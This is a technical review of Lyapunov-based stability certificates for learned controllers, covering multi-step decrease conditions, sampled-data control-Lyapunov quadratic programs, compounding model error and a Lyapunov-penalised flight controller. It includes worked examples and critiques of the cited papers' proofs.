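A learned value function introduces a further error because it satisfies the first equation only approximately. If r(x) + γV(x⁺) exceeds V(x) by b, the change in V is b/γ higher than the formula gives. Near the target, where r and V are small, even a small b can make V increase.

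Choosing a different cost function can help. Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, study policies trained using a control Lyapunov function, which some available input can always decrease. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, study random systems, where a certificate limits the expected value of V at the next step.

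### A weighted decrease over several steps

Long and colleagues keep the cost and relax the decrease condition. Let x₁, …, x_M be the next M states from x. The generalised condition is

(1/M)[σ₁(x)V(x₁) + … + σ_M(x)V(x_M)] < V(x),

where the weights σᵢ(x) are non-negative and average at least 1. In the example above, equal weights over two steps give (4 + 0)/2 = 2, which is below 3.8.

The condition comes from *Flexible-step Model Predictive Control based on Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2022), which concerns controllers that plan several inputs and may apply more than one before planning again. *Flexible-step MPC for Switched Linear Systems with No Quadratic Common Lyapunov Function* (Fürnsinn, Ebenbauer and Gharesifard, 2024) applies it to switched linear systems for which no single quadratic function decreases at every step in every mode.

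The condition still proves stability because at least one of the next M states must have a lower V than x. If none did, the weighted average could not be below V(x). From that lower state the same argument applies again, so V falls along a sequence of times at most M steps apart. On a bounded region, the continuity argument from the one-step theorem shows that these values tend to zero. The states in between also approach the target, because a continuous closed loop that starts close to the target cannot move far from it in M − 1 steps. (The printed stability proof assumes that the distance to the target falls whenever V does. This isn't true in general, but comparing sublevel sets instead repairs the proof.)

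If the weights may depend on the state, the condition requires only that V be lower at some step within the next M, because putting all the weight on that step satisfies the inequality. An engineer could therefore check the smallest of the M future values and ignore the weights.

The state may now leave a sublevel set temporarily. One example is the system that sends (x₁, x₂) to (0.15x₂, 2x₁), with V the distance from the origin. From (1, 0) the state moves to (0, 2) and then to (0.3, 0), so V goes from 1 to 2 to 0.3. With M = 2 and weights 0.4 and 1.6, the weighted average is 0.64, and the condition holds at every state other than the origin. But after one step the state is outside the sublevel set V ≤ 1. In general, V at step i can be up to M/σᵢ times its starting value, so physical limits need a separate check.

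### The equivalent one-step function

With constant weights, a multi-step certificate can be converted into an ordinary Lyapunov function W. For two steps, Long and colleagues propose W(x) = V(x) + bV(x⁺), with b below half the smaller weight. Their proof that W decreases drops a positive term, and the result doesn't always hold. In the example, b would have to be below 0.2, and W would rise from 1 + 2b to 2 + 0.3b.

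A different coefficient does work. If the weights average exactly 1, choose b = σ₂/2. Then

W(x⁺) − W(x) = ½[σ₁V(x₁) + σ₂V(x₂)] − V(x),

where x₁ and x₂ are again the next two states. The right-hand side is negative by assumption. In the example, b = 0.8, and W falls from 2.6 to 2.24 to 0.78. For more steps, the coefficient of V at step j is the sum of all later weights divided by M. Zero weights are allowed, and weights of 0 and 2 give V(x) + V(x⁺), the function that worked for the uncontrolled system of de Brusse and colleagues in the first section.

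Extra steps can also make a stability test less conservative. In the doubling system from the first section, the policy is stable for γ above 1/3, but the standard matrix-inequality test proves stability only above 0.809. Long and colleagues lower this bound to 0.623 with M = 2 and weights 1.54 and 0.46, and larger M brings it closer to 1/3.

However, this system's value function falls at every step for all γ above 1/3, so a multi-step condition is unnecessary. The one-step test is loose because it replaces V with the undiscounted cost, 4.24x², and r with x², which leaves out the cost of control. It also drops the factor 1/γ from the cost term, and restoring that factor alone lowers the bound on γ from 0.809 to 0.764.

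### Certifying policies that are already trained

For a trained policy with value function J, Long and colleagues use

V(x) = |J(x) − J(0)| + |φ(x) − φ(0)| + 0.01‖x‖²,

where φ is a neural network that learns the correction. The absolute values and the last term make V zero at the target and positive elsewhere. Another network takes the state and outputs M weights that average 1. Both have three layers of width 64.

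The training data are simulated trajectories of M steps from random starting states. For each trajectory, the loss is the amount by which the weighted average of V exceeds 0.98V(x), or zero if it doesn't, so the target is a decrease of at least 2%. Training changes φ and the weights together while the policy stays fixed. It took about 40 minutes for a pendulum and four hours for a cart-pole.

The correction can only add to the value function, but this is not a serious restriction. If a linear closed loop has any quadratic Lyapunov function, adding a large enough multiple of it to the value function gives another Lyapunov function. A successful certificate may therefore depend mostly on the correction rather than the value function.

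The pendulum's motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly. It can hold the pendulum still only up to about 24° from upright, so the policy has to swing it back and forth to gain momentum. The cart-pole has to swing its pole up in a similar way. Long and colleagues tested policies trained with PPO, SAC and TD-MPC, three standard learning algorithms.

| | Pendulum | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|
| Policies tested | PPO, SAC, TD-MPC | SAC, TD-MPC |
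| Steps in the condition, M | 15 | 20 |
| Random test states | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Test states that satisfy the condition | 100% | 100% |
| Radius of the excluded ball | 0.05 | 0.5 |

They left out the PPO policy for the cart-pole because it failed to stabilise the system from some starting states.

These results are strong evidence but not proofs. With no failures among 10,000 independent random states, we can be 95% confident that at most about 0.03% of states violate the condition. Using Lipschitz constants to cover the states between grid points is harder than in a one-step check. If the closed loop has Lipschitz constant K, two states τ apart may be Kⁱτ apart after i steps, so the required margin grows with the number of steps. For K = 1.2 and 15 equally weighted steps, it is about three times the one-step margin.

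This method needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state, but it doesn't need the system's equations. It treats the simulator as exact.

*MSACL* (2025) uses a multi-step condition while the policy is still learning. Many sequences recorded early in training do not show the required exponential decay, so the method labels each sequence by whether it meets the condition. The network for V can then distinguish stabilising behaviour from violations.

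### Larger regions with a formal proof

In another set of experiments, Long and colleagues train a controller and V together, then prove the multi-step condition with the α,β-CROWN verifier. Here they assume the dynamics are known exactly. They also fix the weights, because verifying a weight network as well is too difficult with current tools. For the pendulum, a grid search gave weights of 0.4 and 1.6 for two steps, and 0.3, 1.5 and 1.2 for three.

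The verifier checks that every state with V below the chosen level satisfies the condition, and that its next M states stay inside the checked box. The state may leave the sublevel set, but it must return within M steps, so every trajectory that starts in the set still converges to the target.

| Volume of the certified region | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Share of the box, three steps |
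|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 42.87 | 76.68 | 89.59 | 16% |
| Path tracking | 21.81 | 23.42 | 23.93 | 66% |
| Planar drone | 103.26 | 109.45 | 113.53 | 4% |

The pendulum's region more than doubles, while the other two grow by about 10%. The drone's state has six dimensions, so a region with 10% more volume is only about 1.6% wider in each direction. The one-step pendulum result is also a fairly weak baseline, because Wu and colleagues certified a region of size 61 with a one-step condition, for a pendulum of the same mass and length and the same checked box. The comparison is still useful because Long and colleagues use the same training approach for every M.

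Verification takes longer with more steps, because the verifier has to bound every intermediate state, and each step applies the policy and the dynamics again. Long and colleagues don't have a method for finding the smallest number of steps, M, that works.

The proofs apply to Euler models with a sampling period T of 0.05 seconds and include no margin for model error. At its full torque of 6 newton-metres, the pendulum's motor produces an angular acceleration of about 160 radians per second squared. The Euler model leaves out the movement this acceleration causes within a single step, which is ½T² × 160 = 0.2 radians, or about 11°.

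### How model error compounds

Suppose the model's one-step error is at most ε, and let eₖ be the distance between the real and the predicted state after k steps. In the next step, the closed loop can stretch this distance by a factor of up to K, and the model makes a new error of up to ε. So eₖ₊₁ ≤ Keₖ + ε, and therefore

eₖ ≤ ε(1 + K + K² + … + Kᵏ⁻¹).

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves this bound for a fixed sequence of inputs, including for random systems. The bound is tight for deterministic linear models. K can be the smaller of the Lipschitz constants of the real system and the model. The same proof works for a closed loop, so an engineer can use the constant of the learned model under the policy, which is computable even when the real system is unknown, but the bound ε must still be obtained separately.

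For ε = 0.01, the bound on the prediction error is:

| Steps ahead | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.050 | 0.074 |
| 15 | 0.020 | 0.150 | 0.720 |
| 20 | 0.020 | 0.200 | 1.867 |

The error never exceeds ε/(1 − K) when K is below 1, because old errors shrink as new ones arrive, but it grows exponentially when K is above 1.

The one-step margin L_V ε becomes L_V times the weighted average of these errors. The 2% decrease that Long and colleagues require may then offset very little model error. At a state where V = 1, with L_V = 1 and 15 equally weighted steps, it offsets ε up to about 0.011 for K = 0.5 but only about 0.0008 for K = 1.2.

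### When looking further ahead helps

If all the weight is on the last step, extending the check from k − 1 to k steps raises the margin by L_V εKᵏ⁻¹. The extra step is worthwhile only if it lowers V by more than this amount. With ε = 0.01, L_V = 1 and K = 1.2, the fifth step must lower V by more than 0.021, and the fifteenth by more than 0.128.

If V already falls at every step, checking the decrease over more steps may not help. For the scalar model 0.5x with V = |x|, the decrease over k steps is (1 − 0.5ᵏ)|x| and the error is at most 2ε(1 − 0.5ᵏ). The check passes where |x| > 2ε for every k.

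In the two-dimensional example above, by contrast, a one-step check of V fails even with a perfect model, because V doubles from (1, 0). Two steps multiply every state by 0.3, so the two-step check can pass. With ε = 0.01 and all the weight on the last step, it passes beyond these distances from the target:

| Steps | Fall in V | Error bound from powers of K = 2 | Error bound from the exact k-step maps |
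|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| 4 | 91% | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| 6 | 97% | 0.647 | 0.043 |

The closed loop doubles some errors in one step but shrinks all of them to 30% over two. Using powers of K treats errors as if they doubled at every step. Bounding several steps as a single map takes account of the actual behaviour, just as bounding the whole closed loop did for the grid check. Even with this bound, the threshold stays at 0.043 beyond two steps.

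The equivalent one-step function W(x) = V(x) + V(x⁺) has the same threshold. W falls by 70% of V(x), but its Lipschitz constant is 3, so its one-step margin is 3ε. The multi-step condition makes a certificate easier to find here, but the certificate tolerates no more model error than W does.

The compounding bound also becomes useless for value functions that sum costs over an unlimited future, if K is above 1. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem for policies that are optimal for a model but run on a different real system. It lets errors compound only over the first N₀ steps, and for the remaining steps it uses the geometric decay of costs under a stabilising policy. Choosing the best N₀ gives a bound that holds for every planning horizon, including an infinite one. If the model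 error is small enough in proportion to the size of the state and input, and γ is close enough to 1, the real system converges exponentially to the target.

In their analysis, discounting slows the growth of errors in the predicted cost but also reduces the decrease in V. Suppose the lowest possible undiscounted cost from any state is at most B times the state-dependent part of the present cost. Each step then multiplies the errors by L√(γ(1 − 1/B)), where L is the model's Lipschitz constant in the state. For B = 5 and L = 1.2, this factor is 1.07 without discounting but 0.99 at γ = 0.85, so the errors stop growing. For B = 5, however, the identity at the start of this section guarantees a decrease in V only when γ is above 0.8, and near that limit almost no decrease is left to cover model error.

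## A controller that enforces the decrease at every sample

An engineer can also enforce the decrease condition while the controller runs, instead of checking a finished policy. At every update, the controller computes the smallest input that makes V fall by a required amount. V must be a control Lyapunov function so that such an input exists.

Earlier controllers of this type constrained the instantaneous rate dV/dt. *Sampled-Data Stabilization with Control Lyapunov Functions via Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programs* (Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues, 2021) instead constrains the change in V that the Euler model predicts over a whole sampling period T.

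### A quadratic constraint on the input

Suppose the rate of change has the form F₀(x) + G(x)u, so that the input enters linearly, as forces and torques usually do. The Euler model's next state, x + T(F₀ + Gu), is then linear in u. Let V = xᵀPx with a positive definite matrix P. The controller picks the smallest u for which

V(x + T(F₀ + Gu)) ≤ V(x) − Tcq‖x‖²,

where q is a decay rate and c, between 0 and 1, is the share of it that the controller demands. The left side is quadratic in u, and its squared term, T²uᵀGᵀPGu, is never negative. The allowed inputs therefore form a convex set, and a standard solver can reliably find the smallest one.

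As T goes to zero, the squared term disappears and the condition becomes the older constraint on dV/dt. With a single input, that constraint usually limits u on one side only. The squared term adds a limit on the other side, because too strong an input would overshoot within the period.

A quadratic V rarely works for a nonlinear system in its original coordinates, so Taylor and colleagues require the system to be feedback linearisable. This means that, in suitable coordinates, feedback can cancel the nonlinear terms and leave a linear equation dx/dt = Ax + Bv for the controlled variables x, with a new input v. A robot arm with a motor at every joint is a typical example. A linear policy v = −Kx stabilises the linear system, and P and q come from the Lyapunov equation of the closed loop.

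The Euler step has to use the new coordinates to keep V quadratic in u. A step in the old coordinates would also predict a state that is linear in u, but the nonlinear change of coordinates would then make the prediction nonlinear in u.

The system may have other variables, z, that the input does not directly affect. Their motion while x stays at zero, called the zero dynamics, must be stable on its own. A cart-pole fails this requirement if only the pole's angle and its rate are controlled, since the cart can roll away at constant speed with the pole upright.

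### What the stability theorem assumes

The theorem gives practical stability from a neighbourhood of the target if T is short enough. It rests on one-step consistency, from the section on the Euler model, and makes these assumptions:

- The dynamics in the new coordinates have a Lipschitz constant on every bounded region, and the engineer knows them exactly.
- The zero dynamics converge exponentially from nearby states.
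- While the controller holds its input, the state stays where the change of coordinates is valid. Taylor and colleagues note that this may be intractable to verify.
- The input has no limits.

Without input limits, the cancelling feedback with v = −Kx shows that a solution exists. If M = A − BK, it changes V in the Euler model by −TxᵀQx + T²xᵀMᵀPMx, where Q is the matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is q. This satisfies the constraint for every T up to

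(1 − c)q/λ_max(MᵀPM).

The optimised input is never larger than this feedback, which does not depend on T, so the input cannot grow like 1/T as the gains for the double integrator did. The same reasoning works if the controller stays as close as possible to a learned policy's input instead of to zero. The optimised input is then at most the size of the cancelling feedback plus twice the size of the policy's input.

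### A simulation with five updates per second

The paper tests one system,

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = 10 sin x₁ + u, dz/dt = x₁² − z,

which is an upright pendulum with an extra variable z. The sampling period is 0.2 seconds, c is 0.5, and the system starts at (1, 0, 1). With the rate constraint, the controller fails to stabilise the system. With the sampled constraint, it succeeds. The formula above allows periods up to 0.37 seconds here, but that limit guarantees only that the Euler model has a suitable input.

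The state (0.6, −0.4) shows why the rate constraint fails. For this system, V = √3x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + √3x₂² and q = 1. At this state, V is 0.42, and with no input it falls at a rate of 1.56, three times the required 0.52, so the controller with the rate constraint applies no input. But gravity then accelerates the pendulum outwards for 0.2 seconds, and V rises to 2.51.

| At (0.6, −0.4) with T = 0.2 | Rate constraint | Sampled constraint |
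|---|---|---|
| Allowed inputs | above −5.60 | −6.05 to −4.24 |
| Chosen input | 0 | −4.24 |
| V after one period in the real system | 2.51 | 0.38 |

The paper's comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the rate constraint requires the full decay rate and the sampled constraint requires only half. Halving the rate constraint's requirement would not change the outcome at this state, since zero input already exceeds the full requirement. The comparison also covers only one system, one sampling period and one starting state, so it provides little evidence about performance in general.

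The rate constraint can be enough when sampling is fast. At T = 0.01, zero input lowers V from 0.421 to 0.411 at the same state. *CBF-RL* (2025) uses a rate constraint of this kind to keep a policy safe during reinforcement learning, and justifies it on the grounds that simulation steps are typically 0.01 seconds or shorter. *Learning When to Act* (2026) proves that, for a linear feedback held between updates, V falls over every sufficiently short hold.

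### When no input satisfies the constraint

Real actuators have limits, so the constraint may have no solution. Suppose |u| can be at most 8 in the pendulum example. From rest at x₁ = 1, the constraint requires an input between −13.9 and −8.7. Even with u = −8, the pendulum accelerates outwards, and V rises by 0.18 in the model.

When the pendulum starts at rest at x₁ = 0.91, the motor is just strong enough to push it back. V can fall by at most 0.04, but the constraint requires a decrease of 0.08, so the optimisation has no solution here either, although full force would bring the system closer to the target.

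To ensure that the optimisation always has a solution, designers usually add a slack variable δ ≥ 0 to the right-hand side of the decrease constraint and penalise δ in the objective. The proof no longer applies at any update where δ exceeds the required decrease, because V may then rise and the state may leave the certified sublevel set.

A penalty proportional to δ² with finite weight relaxes the constraint slightly wherever the constraint affects the chosen input, even where a solution without slack exists. A penalty proportional to δ avoids this if its weight is large enough.

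A margin for model error makes the constraint harder to satisfy. The paper includes no such margin, but one is easy to add for a quadratic V. Because √V is a norm, an error of up to ε in the next state raises √V by at most √λ_max(P) ε. Write D for the required decrease. It is then enough that

V(f̂(x, u)) ≤ (√(V(x) − D) − √λ_max(P) ε)²,

provided the difference inside the bracket on the right is not negative. This constraint is still convex in u. At (0.6, −0.4), an ε of 0.02 narrows the allowed inputs to between −5.65 and −4.65, and above about 0.029 no input remains. The Euler error for the chosen input of −4.24 is 0.058, twice that limit. V does fall in the real system, but by 0.044 instead of the 0.052 in the model, and no worst-case margin for an error of this size could have proved in advance that it would fall.

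### Learning a correction on a simulated Segway

If F₀ and G are wrong, the predicted change in V is wrong too. Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2019), in *Episodic Learning with Control Lyapunov Functions for Uncertain Robotic Systems*, learn a correction to the rate of V. Since the input enters linearly, the true rate has the form

dV/dt = (rate in the model) + a(x)ᵀu + b(x).

The unknown a has one component per input and b is a single number, however many state variables there are. For the simulated Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle, this leaves two functions to learn instead of four.

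The simulated vehicle has four state variables and one input, the motor voltage. Its parameters, apart from gravity, differ from the model's by up to 10%. The task is to follow a planned sequence of pitch angles. Learning starts from a simple proportional-derivative controller and repeats the following steps 20 times:

1. Run the current controller with random changes to its input. These are up to 20% of the input for ten runs and then shrink to zero.
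2. Calculate V along the run and differentiate it numerically.
3. Fit two neural networks, for a and b, to the data from all runs so far.
4. Calculate the extra input that satisfies the corrected rate constraint, and add a fraction of it to the original controller. This fraction grows from 0.01 to 0.99 over the 20 runs.

The random changes are necessary because a and b cannot be determined separately from data with only one input per state. Suppose the controller always applies u = 2 at some state, and the model's rate there is too low by 0.6. Then a = 0.3, b = 0 and a = 0, b = 0.6 both fit the data, but at u = −2 the first pair gives a correction of −0.6 and the second gives +0.6.

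The system failed to follow the plan and ended up tilted the wrong way under a controller that used the uncorrected model. The final learned controller followed the plan clearly better than both this controller and the original one. Ten repetitions of the whole procedure gave similar results, although the spread grew slightly as the controller relied more on the networks.

The Segway controller also uses a slack variable δ, because near the planned path the input hardly affects V and the optimisation becomes ill-conditioned. The penalty on the slack is Cg²δ², where C is a weight and g is the coefficient of u in the corrected rate, so the penalty weakens near the path. Ignoring a smoothing term in the objective, the controller leaves out a fraction 1/(1 + Cg⁴) of the necessary correction. If this fraction is 1% at some state, it is 45% where g is a third as large. The vehicle therefore tends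 to stay near the path without converging to it exactly.

### How accurate the correction must be

The Segway paper does not prove a bound on the networks' error. *A Control Lyapunov Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection to State Stability* (Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues, 2019) derives what such a bound would have to satisfy. Suppose the remaining error in the estimated rate of change of V, at the input the controller applies, is at most μ throughout a region. If the controller keeps the corrected estimate of this rate at or below −q‖x‖², V decreases in the real system wherever ‖x‖ > √(μ/q). The state converges to the smallest sublevel set of V that contains the ball ‖x‖ ≤ √(μ/q), provided that set lies within the region.

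With q = 1 and μ = 0.04, the ball has radius 0.2. For the V in the pendulum example above, the sublevel set around the ball extends to 0.39. Halving the size of this set requires reducing the error to a quarter of its value.

The paper also shows how to calculate μ from data. Near a measured state, the error in the rate can exceed the measured error by at most an amount that depends on the distance from that state, how V's gradient changes, and bounds on the size and Lipschitz constants of the errors in F₀ and G. A linear program then finds the worst a and b consistent with all the data. The result is finite only if the inputs in the data vary enough. The formula treats the measured rates of V as exact, although numerical differentiation introduces an error. The Lipschitz constants again have to come from prior knowledge.

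In a simulated pendulum with mass and length off by up to 30%, the learned controller stayed close to its training data, where the bound was small. A controller based on the uncorrected model left that region.

All this concerns continuous updates. A correction to the rate of V doesn't fully correct the sampled constraint, because

V(x + TF) = V(x) + T∇V · F + T²FᵀPF,

and the last term depends on the whole of F. An engineer would need a separate bound on the system's speed to cover it, in addition to the Euler error. Two quadrotor controllers that adapt to disturbances illustrate what sampling costs. *Robust Adaptive Lyapunov-Based MPC for Nonlinear Systems* (2026) finds that holding the input adds a term proportional to T to the disturbance, and *A Sliced Learning Framework for Online Disturbance Identification* retains practical stability with a slightly larger final neighbourhood.

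### Margins that change the controller

In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) obtain the margin from test runs. Their constraint requires the rate of change of V in a learned model to be at most −κV − r‖∇V‖, where κ is the decay rate and r bounds the model error along a run. To choose r, they record the largest model error in each run and take a high quantile of these errors. With 99 runs, for example, the 90th smallest value bounds the error in a new run with probability at least 90%.

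This probability applies only to the controller that produced the runs. Putting r into the constraint changes the controller, which may then visit states where the model is less accurate. Their example uses the safety constraint x ≥ 0 and the model dx/dt = u, while the real system obeys dx/dt = −(1 + x)u. The original controller applies u = −0.3 and is always safe. To satisfy the calibrated margin of 1.34, the new controller pushes in the direction that is safe in the model. In the real system, every run becomes unsafe within two time units.

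Their solution limits how much the controller may change between rounds of testing. Suppose changing the margin by some amount changes the largest error in a run by at most s times that amount. If the current margin is 0.2, the measured quantile is 0.3 and s = 0.2, the next margin must be 0.325. With high confidence in the test data, V then decays at the required rate during at least a chosen share of new runs. The guarantee covers runs of fixed length from the same distribution of starting states. Calculating s requires Lipschitz constants for the real system, and the bound grows exponentially with the length of the run. The main results are for continuous time, with discrete-time versions in an appendix.

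### Adjusting V instead of the input

Osinenko (2026), in *Continuous-Time Critic as a Lyapunov Function*, requires a critic (a learned value function) to decrease from one sample to the next. The critic V(x, θ), with adjustable parameters θ, also determines the policy. At each update, the controller predicts the next state under the held input, then adjusts θ so that V at the predicted state with the new parameters is lower than V at the current state with the old ones. Changing θ alone cannot bring V to zero, because V stays above a fixed positive function of ‖x‖ for every allowed θ.

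This constraint can also become infeasible. For dx/dt = x + u, let V = θx² with θ between 0.1 and 1, and let u = −2θx. At θ = 0.1 the input is too weak to stabilise the system, so x grows. V must then rise because θ cannot go any lower to offset the growth in x, even though θ = 0.75 is within the allowed range and would stabilise the system.

Osinenko tested the method on a simulated cart-pole with a force limit of 12 newtons, updating the input every 2 milliseconds. Starting from 600 random states, including 200 with the pole near its hanging position, the controller balanced the pole every time and passed every numerical check of the decrease. A version with a 4-millisecond period also balanced the pole from all 300 states tested, but V did not decrease as required in one run. That version also used a different input penalty, so the longer period may not be the cause.

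On 100 starts near hanging, Osinenko compared the 2-millisecond controller with model predictive control, which updated every 100 milliseconds.

| Median | Adapted critic | Model predictive control |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 1,209 | 420 |
| Time to settle | 8.4 s | 3.8 s |
| Largest cart displacement | 6.0 m | 1.8 m |

In a separate benchmark on six starting states, the median computing time per simulated second was 0.23 seconds for the adapted critic and 0.38 seconds for model predictive control.

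The simulations have no model error, measurement noise or computing delay. The proof that the constraint stays feasible is an exact calculation that covers only the region within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of the target, so the evidence for the swing-up is numerical.

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) imposes the decrease on the policy's weights during training, which avoids solving an optimisation at every update. The trained policy runs without an online constraint, but its guarantee requires the decrease to hold at every state in the region, not just at the states it visits.

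## A flight controller trained with the decrease condition as a penalty

Enforcing the decrease at every update takes computing time, and the constraint may have no solution. Adding the condition to the training objective as a penalty takes less computation and favours policies that lower V. Li and van Kampen (2025), in *Lyapunov Function-guided Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, do this for a simulated aerial vehicle whose controller learns in flight. They start from the grid inequality of Berkenkamp and colleagues, but their final penalty includes none of that inequality's margins. The penalty can improve the controller, but it does not prove stability.

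### Two learning agents

The simulation covers only the vehicle's pitching motion. The state consists of the angle of attack α, between the vehicle's axis and the oncoming air, and the pitch rate q, the speed at which the nose turns up or down. A control surface with deflection δ produces the turning moment. With the paper's parameters, in degrees and seconds, the equations are approximately

dα/dt = 3.57 cos α · [φ_z(α) − 0.034δ] + q

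dq/dt = 65.2 · [φ_m(α) − 0.206δ]

where φ_z and φ_m describe the aerodynamic force and moment for angles up to 20° in either direction.

Two agents share the control task. The higher-level agent chooses a pitch rate that should bring α to its reference. A low-pass filter smooths this command, and the lower-level agent deflects the surface to follow it. Each agent has a policy network and a critic, whose estimate of future cost serves as V. The cost of a step is the predicted squared tracking error plus a small multiple of the squared action. The controller updates every 0.001 seconds, and α has to follow a sine wave with an amplitude of 10° and a period of 10 seconds.

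### The incremental model

To improve its policy, each agent has to predict how its action changes the next state. It uses an incremental model, a local linear model that it re-estimates after every measurement. The companion paper *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (Li and van Kampen, 2025) derives this model in full.

Let Δx_k = x_k − x_{k−1} be the latest change in the state and Δu_k the latest change in the input. The Euler model for two successive steps gives

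x_{k+1} = x_k + T F(x_k, u_k)

x_k = x_{k−1} + T F(x_{k−1}, u_{k−1}).

Subtracting the second line from the first, and replacing the change in F with its linear approximation, gives

Δx_{k+1} ≈ Δx_k + T(A Δx_k + B Δu_k),

where A and B contain the slopes of F with respect to the state and the input.

The incremental model's advantage is that the measured Δx_k already includes the effect of every force that stays constant from one step to the next. For example, balancing the moments at α = 10° takes a deflection of about −11°. If the surface's effectiveness is known only to within 30%, an ordinary model may get the pitch acceleration wrong by 44 degrees per second squared. Most of this error cancels in the incremental model.

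The linear approximation drops the second-order and higher terms in the increments. If the state and input change at bounded rates, the increments are proportional to T and the dropped terms are proportional to T³. For a vehicle that follows the reference exactly, the second-order terms change the predicted pitch rate by at most about 5 × 10⁻⁸ degrees per second per step.

The model that Li and van Kampen print also omits the first-order term in α, although φ_m varies with α. In their model, the change in pitch rate depends only on the previous change in pitch rate and on the deflection. On the same reference, this omission causes an error of up to 9 × 10⁻⁵ degrees per second per step, more than a thousand times as large as the second-order terms. The least-squares fit may hide part of this error by adjusting the other coefficients. The model in the companion paper includes the term.

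Sensor noise would matter much more. Apart from its small correction terms, the model predicts 2x_k − x_{k−1}, so an error of up to e in each measurement can shift the prediction by up to 3e. An error of 0.01 degrees per second in q can have the same effect as an error of 30 degrees per second squared in the pitch acceleration. Li and van Kampen assume noise-free measurements.

Recursive least squares estimates A and B, giving older measurements exponentially less weight. In the companion paper's simulation, the estimates settled within about three seconds. Before that, the estimate of B may have the wrong sign. Training uses this estimate to compute which policy change lowers V, so a wrong sign moves the policy in the direction that raises V.

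A bound on the estimation error would supply part of ε, but the one in the companion paper is not valid. It implies that a single measurement can shrink the combined error of all the coefficients by a known factor. If the deflection did not change during a step, that measurement contains no information about the deflection's effect, and an error in that coefficient remains. The proof uses the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix where the largest is required. A valid bound would have to cover a longer window of varied data and include a limit on how fast the true slopes change.

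### From the inequality to the penalty

Li and van Kampen repeat the derivation of the grid inequality, with the error ε of the incremental model in place of the Gaussian process bound. At a grid point x′, they require

V(f̂(x′)) − V(x′) + L_V ε + L_Δ τ ≤ 0.

If this holds, V does not increase from any state within τ of x′. The condition is therefore sound, but convergence needs a strict inequality, since V could otherwise stay constant.

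They then derive a second version with absolute values:

|V(f̂(x′)) − V(x′)| ≥ L_V ε + L_Δ τ.

This version guarantees only that V changes, so V may rise. For example, the inequality holds if V goes from 1 to 3 and the margin is 0.5. The final condition compares the predicted next state with a value of V. The predicted next state is probably a misprint for the upper bound on the next V that Berkenkamp and colleagues use. The training objective starts from that upper bound, so these errors don't affect it.

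At each state, the objective is

cost + γV(f̂) + λ[V(f̂) + L_V ε − V(x) + L_Δ τ],

where λ is the weight of the penalty. Berkenkamp and colleagues trained with the same objective and λ = 1. Li and van Kampen choose λ by hand and simplify the bracket. They drop V(x), which is correct because the current action cannot change the current value of V. They drop L_Δ τ as a constant, and L_V ε disappears from their final formula without comment. Only λV(f̂) remains, so training favours a low predicted V at the next step, whether or not that V is below the current one.

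L_Δ changes during training because it depends on L_π. Berkenkamp and colleagues keep the term partly because it discourages steep policies. In the companion paper, the policies started almost flat, with weights between −0.01 and 0.01. Without a penalty on changes in the action, the lower-level policy ended up reaching its 20° limit at a pitch-rate error of about 0.1 degrees per second, an average slope of 200. With L_f close to 1, this growth in L_π raises L_Δ from about 2L_V to about 200L_V.

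Most of that increase comes from the loose product of constants. One degree of deflection changes the pitch rate by only 0.013 degrees per second within one period, so separate constants for state and input give about 5L_V. Even so, the required margin more than doubles during training.

### A penalty that favours steep policies

Because the critic's V appears in both remaining terms, the simplified objective is just

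cost + (γ + λ)V(f̂).

Li and van Kampen set λ to 500 for the higher-level agent and 0.1 for the lower-level one. With the companion paper's discount factor of 0.6, the weight on the next V rises from 0.6 to 500.6 for the higher-level agent and to 0.7 for the lower-level one.

A discount factor of 0.6 per millisecond also makes V depend almost entirely on costs in the next few milliseconds. A cost ten steps (0.01 seconds) ahead counts for only 0.6% of its value. The tracking error hardly changes in that time, so V is roughly 2.5 times the present cost, and the penalty mostly duplicates the effect of the cost itself.

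The penalty mainly reduces the influence of control effort on the agent's actions. Suppose the higher-level agent's model is e⁺ = e + Tq, where e is the tracking error and e⁺ its next value, and that the effort term in the objective is 5 × 10⁻⁶ q², as in the companion paper. Without the penalty, the pitch rate that minimises the objective is −333e. With λ = 500 it is −996e, almost exactly −e/T, which would remove the whole error in one step. For the double integrator in an earlier section, similar gains stabilised the Euler model but not the real system.

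The low-pass filter causes the problem here. In the companion paper, it has a natural frequency of 20 radians per second and a damping factor of 0.7. Even if dα/dt always equals the filtered command, the loop is stable only for gains below 28. The agent's one-step model leaves out the filter, so V falls in the model under gains that would make the real loop oscillate. A separate penalty on changes in the action discourages such gains, as the dropped L_Δ τ term would have.

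### Tracking a moving reference

The decrease condition assumes that the system can rest at the target. The tracking error, however, changes at the rate

de/dt = 3.57 cos α · [φ_z(α) − 0.034δ] + q − dα_ref/dt,

where α_ref is the reference. Li and van Kampen point out that this rate is generally not zero when e = 0, so zero error is not an equilibrium. The error stays at zero only if q has exactly the right value at every moment.

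For a constant reference, the policy can learn that value. Holding α at 10° takes a pitch rate of about 7.6 degrees per second, and the policy can associate this rate with α = 10° because α is one of its inputs. A sine wave is harder because the reference passes through zero both rising and falling, at 6.3 degrees per second each time. If the policy's only inputs are e and α, both are zero at each crossing, so it gives the same command both times, and at least one of those commands must be wrong.

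Feedback can reduce the resulting error but not eliminate it. With a gain of K, the error around the zero crossing is roughly 6.3/K, or 0.3° for K = 20. If V is |e|, it falls only where the error is larger than this, so such a policy can achieve practical stability at most. A higher gain reduces the error, which helps explain why the gains grow during training.

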